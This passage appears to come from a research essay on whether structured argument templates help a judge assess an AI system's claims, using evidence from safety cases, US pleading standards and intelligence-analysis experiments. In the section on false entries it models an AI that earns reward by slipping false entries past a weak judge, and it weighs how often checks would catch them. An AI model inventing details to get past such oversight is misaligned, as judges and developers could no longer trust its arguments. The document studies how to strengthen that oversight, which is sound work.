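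Recurring misuse weakens this defence. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already found safety cases that were bureaucratic, written mainly for compliance, and audited for process more than substance. In *Measurement + Control*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, one contributor who favoured writing out the reasons for believing a system safe admitted that "not proper use" was becoming a weaker excuse. If a form regularly leads to box-ticking under deadlines and commercial pressure, it seems fair to count that against the form.

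Still, we can't conclude from the Nimrod crash that safety cases do more harm than good, because inquiries study the aircraft that crashed, not the ones that a safety case may have saved. Sujan (2016) cites studies that found little evidence either way about how well safety cases work as a tool for regulators. But the crash does show that an expensive form can still contain false entries. The money was spent on producing entries, and a false entry about fire equipment cost no more to write than a true one, and probably less, since nobody had to inspect the aircraft.

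### When a false entry costs more than a true one

A middle view between the supporters and the sceptics is that forms work only when someone can check the entries and the arguer loses something by making false ones. Economic theory gives this view some support. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) adds a second kind of message to Crawford and Sobel's model, and the sender incurs a loss for falsifying it. As that loss shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. A form's effect therefore depends on how much more the arguer loses by making a false entry than a true one, and requiring more writing doesn't change that by itself.

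The necessary penalty depends on how often checks succeed. Suppose an AI gains a reward G if a false entry gets through and pays a penalty L if the judge catches it, which happens with probability c. Lying fails to pay when

c × L > (1 − c) × G

If the judge catches half of the false entries, any penalty larger than the reward is enough to deter them. If the judge catches 5%, as in the 100-step argument, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the reward. A penalty that large would also deter honest arguers, because they too make mistakes in long arguments and often can't tell where.

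Many supporters and sceptics could accept the middle view and still disagree about templates, because they expect different values of c. A supporter can point out that even a weak judge can look up precedents, and so may catch a good share of invented ones. A sceptic will reply that a capable arguer can choose a real precedent that doesn't quite fit, and that the judge may lack the expertise to see why.

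## Whether fuller arguments are truer, on the evidence of court pleadings

A template that requires a mechanism and a precedent helps a judge only if arguments that contain them are true more often than arguments that don't. Over nearly two centuries, American courts have repeatedly changed how much a plaintiff must say at the start of a lawsuit, and legal scholars have studied the results. Their evidence bears directly on whether more detailed claims are more often true, although most suits settle without a finding about what happened.

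### From set forms to plausibility

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff says what the defendant did and asks for a remedy. Under the common law, plaintiffs had to fit their disputes into a fixed list of forms of action, such as trespass or debt, each with its own requirements. *The Iqbal Effect* (Brescia, 2012) describes these rules as "rife with tricks and traps", and a court could throw out a case for one misstep. In 1848, New York adopted the Field Code, which replaced the forms with a plain statement of the facts. Lawyers then argued about which statements were facts and which were only conclusions.

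The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure were meant to end that argument in 1938. Rule 8 requires "a short and plain statement of the claim", and its drafters left out the word "facts" on purpose. Under this system of notice pleading, a complaint only had to give the defendant notice of what the suit was about. Plaintiffs could look for proof later, in discovery, when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. *A Closer Look at New Pleading in the Litigation Marketplace* (Dodson, 2015) describes this as a deliberate tradeoff in which courts let in some meritless suits to avoid shutting out good ones.

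In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court adopted a form of heightened pleading, a rule that a complaint must state more specific facts than are needed to give notice of the claim. The plaintiffs accused regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete with each other. They described how similarly the companies had behaved and asserted that an agreement lay behind it. The Court held that similar behaviour didn't by itself suggest an agreement, which the claim required. It also pointed to the enormous cost of discovery.

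Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009) extended the rule to all federal civil suits. Federal officials arrested Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani citizen, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and held him in harsh conditions for months. He alleged that Attorney General John Ashcroft and FBI Director Robert Mueller had approved this treatment because of his race, religion and national origin. The Court tested his complaint in two steps.

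1. Discard conclusory statements, which assert what the plaintiff has to prove without giving supporting facts. The Court set aside the statements that both men had knowingly agreed to mistreat Iqbal because of his religion and race, that Ashcroft was the policy's "principal architect" and that Mueller was "instrumental" in carrying it out.
2. Assume that the remaining statements are true, and ask whether they make the claim plausible in the light of "judicial experience and common sense". What remained was mainly that the FBI had detained thousands of Arab Muslim men, and that both officials had approved holding such detainees in restrictive conditions until the FBI cleared them. Five of the nine justices thought that a lawful search for people connected to the attackers was the likelier explanation.

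Neither step tests whether the plaintiff is telling the truth. Because the judge has to assume that specific allegations are true, a complaint that invents a meeting, with a date and a place, could pass where one that honestly states a suspicion would fail.

### Thin complaints that did as well as full ones

The most direct test of whether fuller complaints are better founded is a 2011 study by Alexander Reinert, a law professor who had represented Iqbal and so was hardly neutral about the new rule. He went through appellate and trial court decisions from 1990 to 1999, when notice pleading was the law. He picked out "thin" complaints, which had met that standard but would have failed a heightened one, and traced how the suits ended. Dodson reports that more than 55% of the thin complaints had merit, and that the difference from a group of fuller complaints was not statistically significant.

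If that's right, a rule against thin complaints doesn't separate good suits from bad ones. For example, if 100 suits have thin complaints, 100 have full ones, and 55 in each group are good, a judge who dismisses every thin complaint keeps 55 of the 110 good suits and 45 of the 90 bad ones. Tossing a coin for each suit would give the same result on average.

One reason for caution is that few federal suits reach a verdict, so a success rate above one half must consist largely of settlements. A settlement is poor evidence that a claim was true, because its terms are often secret and defendants sometimes pay to end a weak suit when fighting it would cost more.

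The other is selection, because Reinert could study only suits that had produced a judicial decision. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, revisit George Priest and Benjamin Klein's hypothesis that litigated disputes are neither a random nor a representative sample of all disputes. If just 30 of every 100 thin complaints had merit, but lawyers dropped 46 of the 70 bad ones before any court ruled on them, 30 of the remaining 54 would have merit. That is about 56%, compared with 30% of all thin complaints.

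Detail might also be a better guide to a claim's merit under a compulsory rule than it was in the 1990s, when a lawyer with plenty of evidence could file a thin complaint because the law required nothing more. Once the law requires facts, that lawyer will supply them, and a larger share of the complaints that stay thin will come from people who have no facts to give. Supporters of templates can fairly point out that Reinert's sample comes from a period without such a requirement.

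Sisk and Heise, in *Too Many Notes?*, studied civil appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and found that longer briefs were strongly correlated with success for the side bringing the appeal. This might mean that stronger cases take longer to explain, but because the judges had read the briefs, it might also mean only that longer briefs are more persuasive.

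### What happened when the rule changed

The Twombly and Iqbal decisions offered another test by raising the pleading standard. If a higher standard screens out bad suits, dismissals should rise and the surviving suits should be better. Early studies mostly found little difference in how often judges granted motions to dismiss before and after the decisions.

Gelbach (2012), in *Locking the Doors to Discovery?*, showed why comparing grant rates under the old and new rules could mislead. Judges may treat the same suits more harshly, but defendants may also file motions they wouldn't have filed before, plaintiffs may decide not to sue, and the two sides may settle different disputes. Suppose judges granted 60 of 100 motions under the old rule and 90 of 150 under the new one. The grant rate is 60% both times, yet 30 more plaintiffs have lost, equal to 20% of those who faced motions under the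 new rule.

Gelbach (2015), in *Can We Learn Anything About Pleading Changes from Existing Data?*, gives the general formula for the smallest share of these plaintiffs that the change could have harmed:

minimum share harmed = (motions granted after − motions granted before) ÷ motions filed after

A plaintiff counts as harmed if the suit would have reached discovery or a settlement under the old rule, but lost at least one claim to a motion under the new one. Data from the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, gave these results:

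| Type of suit | Motions that succeeded, 2006 | Motions that succeeded, 2010 | Minimum share of plaintiffs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 60.3% | 68.1% | 18.1% |
| Employment discrimination | 60.9% | 61.1% | 15.4% |
| Contract, injury and other | 55.2% | 56.3% | 21.5% |

In the last two rows, almost all of the effect comes from defendants filing more motions. The estimate holds only if the new rule caused that increase, but the 2008 financial crisis also fell between the two years. Gelbach left out suits over financial instruments for this reason, but the crisis may have affected other disputes too.

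These shares cover only suits that faced a motion. Hubbard (2017), in *The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal*, notes that defendants filed one in only about 6% of cases during the first six months, so Gelbach's minimum is roughly 1% of all cases. Hubbard's own study combined court records on more than 700,000 cases with a closer reading of nearly 2,000. For plaintiffs with lawyers, he found no appreciable change in settlements, in the number of suits or in dismissals that barred the plaintiff from suing again. People without lawyers may have suffered much more. Lawyers changed how they wrote complaints and motions, but this had little effect on outcomes.

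State courts allow a cleaner comparison, because some states adopted the stricter standard and others didn't. Michalski and Wood (2017), in *Twombly and Iqbal at the State Level*, compared Nebraska, which switched in 2010, with up to 12 states that kept their old standards between 2006 and 2013. They found no fall in the number of suits and no significant change in the length of complaints or the number of claims. Motions to dismiss didn't become more common or more successful either, though Michalski and Wood call that finding more tentative because of gaps in the data. Nebraska is less useful as a test of whether detail improves the quality of claims, because if complaints didn't get longer, the rule may never have produced fuller arguments.

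Hubbard's earlier article, *A Fresh Look at Plausibility Pleading* (2016), offers an explanation for such small effects. Hubbard imagines courts that never dismiss a complaint for lack of facts. Litigation is expensive, so defendants would settle with plaintiffs whose cases were worth pursuing and ignore the others, who would give up. A plaintiff with a strong case would want to prove its strength early, and so would write a detailed complaint even if no rule required it. On this account, lawyers do most of the screening before a judge sees anything. In *Plausible Theory, Implausible Conclusions* (2016), Hoffman disputes Hubbard's further claim that the stricter rule helps plaintiffs by ending doomed suits before the plaintiffs have spent much money.

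These studies give little sign that demanding more facts left courts with better suits, which is the most important test of whether the demand separates good suits from bad. *Measuring the Impact of Plausibility Pleading* (Reinert 2015) found that suits that survived a motion to dismiss were less likely to succeed in 2010 than in 2006. If the filter had removed mainly bad suits, the survivors should have been more likely to succeed. According to a summary of Reinert's figures by Public Citizen, a consumer group, the dismissal rate rose from 42% to 59% for individuals with lawyers, but only from 37% to 38% for corporations. Gelbach also found in a draft study, according to Dodson, that the rate of summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, hadn't changed. It should have fallen if weak suits had already gone. A recession or harsher treatment at later stages could explain some of these results,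 and Hubbard's steadier dismissal figures are a reason for caution about the 17-point rise.

### How judges applied the two steps

The effect of a template also depends on whether judges follow its instructions. *Conclusory Pleading on the U.S. Courts of Appeals After Iqbal* (Farhang, 2026) examined a random sample of 1,093 appeals from 2002 to 2019. Courts discussed whether allegations were conclusory in about 6% of appeals before Twombly and 12% in the decade after Iqbal. The issue came up about three times as often in civil rights claims as in others, particularly in civil rights claims about policing and workplace discrimination.

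The Iqbal decision requires courts to go through a complaint statement by statement, but the appeals courts almost never did. They usually formed one judgement about the whole complaint, or about a key assertion in its context. None of the courts called the allegations conclusory and then found the claim plausible. Farhang quotes a respectable defence of this approach from the law professor Robert Bone, who argues that a very general statement does no harm if other statements fill in the detail. But a judge of AI arguments could just as easily skip the separate checks, form an overall impression, and rate the mechanism and the precedent to match it.

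Two of Farhang's other results are harder to interpret. Plaintiffs were more likely to win appeals that raised the conclusory issue, perhaps because defendants had begun to use the argument in weak cases. In a large group of civil rights claims, judges' race and gender didn't predict outcomes before Twombly but did after Iqbal. Panels with women or non-White judges then ruled for plaintiffs more often. Farhang found no sign that the conclusory test was responsible. A looser standard of plausibility might explain the change, since judges' "common sense" about police behaviour depends on their own experience.

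The Supreme Court has used the new standard sparingly. Reinert, in *Notice Pleading's Quiet Return* (2025), counts only two decisions since Iqbal in which the Court found a complaint's facts insufficient, one in 2014 and one in 2020. In the 2014 case, protesters said that officials had moved them because of their views, but they had attached a map that supported a security explanation. Supporters hope required parts will work this way, with arguers supplying the material that exposes the weakness in their case. The Court still applies the standard, however. In 2025 it rejected an allegation by Mexico against American gun companies as "all speculation", a decision that Dodson, in *Twiqbal* (2026), cites as another example of the two steps being merged.

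### Demanding hard evidence in securities fraud

In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which set stricter rules for suits in which shareholders accuse a company of misleading them. The complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading and give facts that support a "strong inference" that the defendant knew or was reckless. Discovery normally has to wait until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. *Did the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act Work?* recounts that after Enron collapsed, some critics blamed the act for making fraud easier to get away with, while others complained that it had done little to deter bad suits.

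Pritchard, Johnson and Nelson (2007) found in *Do the Merits Matter More?* that the outcomes of suits correlated with the accounting measures they used as signs of merit only after the act. Allegations of insider trading also began to match actual net sales by insiders. They concluded that the act had helped to discourage frivolous suits. However, abnormal insider sales had predicted outcomes before the act but no longer did afterwards.

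Two of the three then tested that conclusion with another colleague in *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (Choi, Nelson and Pritchard, 2009), which estimated how likely lawyers would have been to file pre-1995 suits under the new law. Suits that had settled for nuisance value, meaning a small sum paid to end the case, were no less likely to be filed. The suits less likely to be filed were those that had earned more than nuisance value but lacked hard evidence of fraud, such as a company's correction of its own accounts. Choi and colleagues concluded that the act had in effect changed the definition of merit.

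Both findings can be true. If the law requires hard evidence, outcomes will depend on it whether or not it is a reliable sign of fraud. Careful fraud, for example, may never lead a company to correct its accounts. If larger settlements are a fair sign of true claims, the act blocked some true claims without blocking more false ones, which makes screening worse at telling them apart. A template that requires a documented precedent could likewise block a correct but unusual idea from an AI system. A Cato Institute (2023) article also described the record of reform in securities suits as unimpressive, and proposed letting the company's shareholders do the screening.

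### Rules that make false entries costly

Other legal rules are meant to make false statements riskier. Rule 9(b) requires anyone who alleges fraud to state the circumstances "with particularity", which courts usually take to mean who, what, when, where and how. These details make lies easier to catch. Nobody can quickly check an allegation that a director misled investors, but if the plaintiff alleges that the director told investors on 3 March that sales had doubled, the defendant can produce a recording of the meeting. The rule lets plaintiffs allege intent and knowledge more generally, since they can rarely prove at the outset what somebody was thinking.

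Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a complaint certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its factual claims have evidence behind them. If a claim doesn't yet have evidence, the lawyer can say so explicitly and certify that discovery will probably produce some. Judges can fine lawyers who break the rule, and have fined some for citing nonexistent cases generated by a language model. But when the opponent requests a penalty, the lawyer first gets 21 days to withdraw the statement. If the lawyer withdraws a falsehood in that period, the penalty L in the earlier inequality about when lying is worthwhile is zero.

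The federal complaints in the pleading studies were already subject to Rule 11, so even the weak link between detail and merit comes from a setting where lying was risky. The link would probably be weaker for an AI system that faces no penalty for inventing details.

The nearest legal counterpart to naming one's weakest link is Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adapted into binding rules. It requires a lawyer to tell the court about any known legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that directly contradicts the client's position, if the opponent hasn't mentioned it. The duty covers only these authorities, which the judge can look up and another lawyer might find, rather than the worst weakness in the case. An omission is therefore much easier to expose than a badly chosen weakest link. An AI template could similarly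 require a list of every known case in which the same patch had failed.

A lawyer's duty to disclose is broader when no opponent is present, for example when one side asks for an emergency order before the other can attend. The lawyer must then tell the judge all the material facts needed for an informed decision, including those that hurt the client's case. By that reasoning, a template should require more disclosure in consultancy, where the AI has no opponent, than in debate.

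### Who holds the missing facts

The most common objection to heightened pleading, that plaintiffs often need facts only the defendants have, applies less to AI. Iqbal couldn't know why Ashcroft and Mueller had approved the detention policy, and the telephone customers couldn't know what the companies had said to each other in private. They needed discovery to learn these facts, but couldn't get it without already having them. The rule could therefore penalize a complaint that was thin because the plaintiff lacked information in the same way as a false one.

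Unlike Iqbal, an AI system defending its own patch usually has access to the relevant facts. It wrote the patch, can read the code and knows more than the judge. Its failure to explain how the patch stops the crash is therefore stronger evidence against its claim than Iqbal's silence about a private conversation was against his. Reinert (2012), in *Pleading as Information-Forcing*, treats strict pleading as a way to make parties bring out information, and warns against applying it bluntly in settings that need more nuance. Such pressure makes more sense when the party has the information or can get it.

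Sometimes an AI system can't supply the facts that a template requires. The decisive logs may be on another company's servers, or the system may have recognised a pattern that it can't put into words. Gelbach's proposal for a similar problem in courts, as Dodson describes it, would require a defendant who challenges a claim as implausible to admit the claim, deny it or declare that they can do neither. A plaintiff who lacked facts that the defendant held could ask for limited discovery before the judge ruled. The equivalent for an AI argument would be to accept "unknown" as an entry, provided that the system names a test that would settle the matter and the judge can have it run.

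A lawyer who gets paid only for winning won't spend weeks interviewing witnesses for a hopeless case, so a detailed complaint shows that somebody thought the case worth the expense. Hubbard's theory depends on detail being believable for this reason. A language model can write false details as easily as true ones, so detail in its arguments doesn't provide the same evidence, and this difference counts against templates.

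## Whether a required procedure improves judgement, on the evidence of intelligence analysis

Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures that intelligence analysts follow to make their reasoning explicit. Unlike pleading rules, which govern what a plaintiff writes down, they are also meant to change how the writer thinks. An argument template might do the same for an AI system if looking for the weakest link in its case led the system to notice a mistake and change its answer. American law has required intelligence agencies to use such techniques since 2004, and a few experiments have compared people who followed one with people who worked however they liked.

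### Why the agencies adopted the techniques

The techniques used to be largely optional. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, trace the change to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which people blamed partly on intelligence failures. Official reviews led to reforms meant to correct analysts' biases, and the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 made the techniques compulsory in the United States. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

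The main target was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. But bias was only part of the problem with the intelligence on Iraq. Some of the most important evidence came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had invented his account of working on biological weapons. A technique for weighing evidence does little to guard against invented evidence unless it requires someone to check the source.

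In a key assumptions check, analysts write down the assumptions behind a conclusion and question each one. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper that did this for four assumptions behind a widely shared view. For each assumption, the CIA paper gave the evidence for and against it, the analysts' confidence in it and what would follow if it were wrong. This resembles naming an argument's weakest link, but an author who has to cover all the main assumptions has less freedom to pick a harmless one.

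In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the objections. According to Artner and colleagues, academic studies have found that this doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes leaves them more confident in the view they already preferred. Perhaps answering a half-hearted objection makes people feel they have tested their view.

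### How ACH ranks hypotheses

Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) more than the other techniques. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, designed it to stop people from building a case for one favourite explanation. It has eight steps:

1. List all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. In each cell, rate how consistent the evidence is with the hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
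4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking would change if a few important pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

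Suppose an engineer uses ACH to find out why the payments program keeps crashing. One hypothesis is that requests collide when they write to the same record, and the other is that a server has faulty memory. Each percentage in this invented matrix is the chance of seeing that piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true. The engineer rates a chance below 50% as −1, exactly 50% as 0, above 50% and up to 90% as +1, and above 90% as +2.

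| Evidence | If requests collide | If memory is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| The logs show a collision just before every crash | +2 (95%) | −1 (20%) |
| Most crashes happen when traffic is low | −1 (40%) | 0 (50%) |
| Most crashes happen on the same server | −1 (40%) | +1 (80%) |
| Restarting the program clears the problem | +1 (80%) | +1 (80%) |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

The last piece of evidence is equally likely under either hypothesis, so step 4 removes it without changing the totals. Faulty memory has only one mark against it, so ACH ranks it as more likely.

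Multiplying the percentages gives a different answer. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known, the chance of seeing all four is

collisions: 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.122

faulty memory: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064

The evidence is therefore 1.9 times as likely if requests collide. ACH doesn't show this because it gives the log entries no more weight than the weak evidence about traffic, even though the entries are nearly five times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

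ACH also has no step for base rates, which are how common each cause is before considering the evidence. If collisions had caused 80% of similar crashes and faulty memory 20%, the odds would start at 4 to 1 in favour of collisions. The evidence would raise them to 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. A common software version of ACH gives more weight to credible and relevant evidence, but it still ignores base rates and support for a hypothesis.

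Mandel and colleagues suggest that the rule about negative ratings may come from misapplying Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. For example, one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But analysts mostly face questions about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one contrary fact rarely settles those.

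### Early tests with mixed results

Folker ran one of the first controlled tests, which a US military college published in 2000. Analysts at military intelligence centres worked on two problems, each with fewer than 20 pieces of evidence. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved their accuracy on one problem and made little difference on the other.

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues used a harder problem, the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and randomly assigned 12 to use Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Everyone received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points of confidence among three possible causes after each round. If people favour what they already believe, the more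 confident they are in a cause, the more they should see the next round of evidence as supporting it.

Among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation between confidence and later ratings of evidence was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ACH seemed to help the novices but not the professionals, who showed less bias even without it. But each of the four groups had only five or seven people. The ACH users also rated each piece of evidence as they read it, while the others rated everything at the end, which might explain part of the difference. And because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion, the experiment couldn't show whether less biased people got closer to the truth.

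### Fifty analysts and a captured man

Mandel and colleagues tested accuracy on a problem with a calculable answer. Fifty British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. Half, chosen at random, had just learned the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in their normal training and had to use it. The others learned it after the experiment.

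All the analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. For example, 90% of the Conda tribe were under 40, compared with 10% of the Bango. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, the man has a 46% chance of being Conda, 31% of being Dengo, 15% of being Bango and 8% of being Acanda.

The ACH group's probabilities were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and the other group's by 21. Random numbers would have been wrong by 33. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that ACH makes people less accurate. It does make a large benefit unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 points in ACH's favour to 11 points against it. Both groups' probabilities for the four tribes also added up to more than 100%, averaging 177% with ACH and 154% without.

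ACH helped analysts recognise which evidence was useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the group that did not use ACH. But analysts who rated the evidence better were hardly any more accurate in the ACH group, whereas they were more accurate in the other group. Mandel and colleagues suggest that ACH's crude scoring may have kept analysts from using what they had noticed about the evidence. An argument template could fail in the same way, by improving individual entries without improving the conclusion.

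Correcting the analysts' numbers afterwards worked much better. If an analyst assigns probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to four mutually exclusive possibilities, they add up to 120%, and subtracting 5 points from each gives the closest set that adds up to 100%. This kind of correction cut the average error for all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging the whole group's corrected answers cut the error to 9 points, a total reduction of 61%.

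Averaging random numbers reduced error by about as much as averaging the analysts' answers, so most of the gain didn't come from hidden knowledge in the group. Averages avoid extreme values, which helped because the right answers to this problem weren't extreme. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not. A developer could average the verdicts of several judge models without requiring anything more from the arguer, though this wouldn't remove an error that all the judges shared.

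Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, went through the same 50 analysts' written work to see what they had done:

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 relevant pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how informative each piece was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether the conclusion was sensitive to a change in assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
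| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Picked the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The procedure clearly got people to do things they would otherwise have skipped, including the check that most resembles looking for a weakest link. It also seems to have distracted them from base rates, which the steps didn't cover. Any fixed list carries this risk, because people can assume that whatever it leaves out is unimportant.

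Many analysts didn't follow the procedure. Only 5 of the 25 ranked the tribes by negative ratings alone, as ACH requires, while 19 combined the evidence for and against, which is arguably more sensible. Just one applied the rating scale consistently to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine people in the other group whose scoring could be checked. Nine analysts filled in a matrix and then reached a conclusion that didn't match it. A defender of ACH can fairly say the experiment didn't test the technique as Heuer designed it. But if many analysts departed from the steps with the instructions in front of them, just after half a day of training, strict compliance in a busy office seems unlikely.

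### Later experiments

Defenders could also object that real analysts rarely get exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, therefore used vaguer evidence with 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. In each of six cases, participants decided whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They used a background check with one answer marked "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants' reports with reliability ratings.

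The cases had no known right answers, so Karvetski and Mandel measured whether people's judgements were consistent. ACH users did no better than others at making the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 100%, or at matching what their own reading of the evidence implied. Each of three cases appeared twice, with the two answers swapped. People's probabilities differed between the two versions by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to evidence they had themselves described as no better than a coin toss, which moved their scores about a third as much as evidence they considered certain.

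Most of these unfavourable results come from an overlapping group of researchers, and Mandel and Dhami have criticised the techniques for years. But others have reached similar conclusions. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith's 2019 study found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In a 2020 experiment by Maegherman and colleagues with 191 law students, those trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias were equally willing to look for evidence that might clear a suspect. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

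Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested the matrix by itself. They gave 161 university students and staff a completed set of ratings for two hypotheses, designed so that people who looked only at supporting evidence would choose the first. With hypotheses in columns, as in ACH, 62% chose it. With the same information in paragraphs, 67% did. With hypotheses in rows, so that people could read across all the evidence about one before moving to the next, 39% did. If this result holds up, the matrix's orientation, which nobody had thought to test, mattered more than whether the information was in a matrix.

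The same paper gives reason to doubt that professionals badly need the help. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence on both sides and 19% relied only on supporting evidence. But they were reading information that somebody had already sorted and rated, so the result is weak evidence of what they would have looked for on their own.

### More favourable reviews

Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, was more favourable. It reviewed research on 12 techniques and found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. A later article reached a similar conclusion about ACH, which Mandel and colleagues call unwarranted because the underlying studies were small, often lacked a proper comparison group and almost never measured accuracy. *The CACHE study* (2008), for example, found less bias in groups whose members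 started with different views than in groups whose members agreed, but everyone in it used a form of ACH. Coulthart also found that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against the standard version of ACH.

Artner and colleagues found in 2014 that none of the agencies they asked routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The agencies' reviews of finished reports didn't try to assess accuracy. Skinner (2011), in *Qualitative Analysis for the Intelligence Community*, had already noted that the agencies remained committed to the techniques while researchers debated whether they worked. But one in three of the 80 analysts in Coulthart's survey said they never used them.

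RAND's pilot study found some evidence that the techniques help. Artner and colleagues read 63 intelligence documents, 18 of which showed some use of the techniques. Those 18 generally covered a wider range of outcomes and separated assumptions from judgements somewhat better. In the others, analysts tended to assume that current trends would continue. But many of the 18 used a technique that consists of writing out alternative scenarios, so it's not surprising that they covered more outcomes. The reviewers also knew which documents had used a technique, and they didn't check which predictions came true.

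Flexible techniques may work better than fixed procedures. The developers of TRACE, a flexible technique, compared it with a fixed sequence of steps and with unaided reasoning, and reported that TRACE produced the best reasoning. The experiment measured the quality of people's reasoning, which doesn't guarantee correct answers. Still, the result is consistent with the experience of the British analysts, who spent effort on a fixed scoring rule that most of them ended up changing.

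### Noise and transparency

In 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock offered a broader explanation for the disappointing results. They argue that the agencies have worried about bias and neglected noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree. Each step of a procedure requires another judgement, which can add noise if the step's terms are vague. ACH, for example, never defines "consistent". One analyst may take it to mean how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and another how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence.

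An example from Mandel and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and that three pieces count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. They differ only in how strong evidence must be to deserve −2:

- The first gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and ranks A as more likely.
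- The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, and has a tie.
- The third gives B three ratings of −1, for a total of −3, and ranks B as more likely.

Chang and Tetlock also pointed out in 2016 that correcting one bias can produce the opposite one. Analysts who have learned to distrust their conclusions may become underconfident, and an agency that measures only overconfidence won't notice. A judge who sees a weakness in every argument could likewise become too suspicious of true claims.

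Defenders reply that the techniques were not meant only to improve accuracy. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a summary of the standard handbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, says the techniques make an analyst's thinking easier for colleagues to review and criticise. A reader who can see the matrix can dispute one rating or add a hypothesis the author forgot.

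This is a good reply, and it's closer to the purpose of an argument template than the claim about accuracy. Most of the experiments tested whether a procedure improved the judgement of the person following it. None of them tested whether a second person caught more mistakes when given the finished matrix. ACH's failure to make analysts more accurate is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a template would help a judge.

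The evidence on transparency isn't encouraging, though. Nine of 25 analysts reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices, and in those cases a reader would learn little from the matrix about why the analyst reached that conclusion. Artner and colleagues also found that, in one of their samples, most documents with alternative scenarios didn't explain where the scenarios had come from. They warn that the techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises", which is what happened to the Nimrod safety case.

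### Trying to be right and trying to win

Tests of these techniques on language models have only recently begun. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 cases from sources such as accident reports and scientific papers, removed the conclusions and asked 15 models for hypotheses worth investigating. When the models worked as agents with instructions for ACH and other structured techniques, the effects varied from model to model. Another model judged the results for qualities such as insight and breadth, so the experiment can't show whether the techniques increased the number of true hypotheses.

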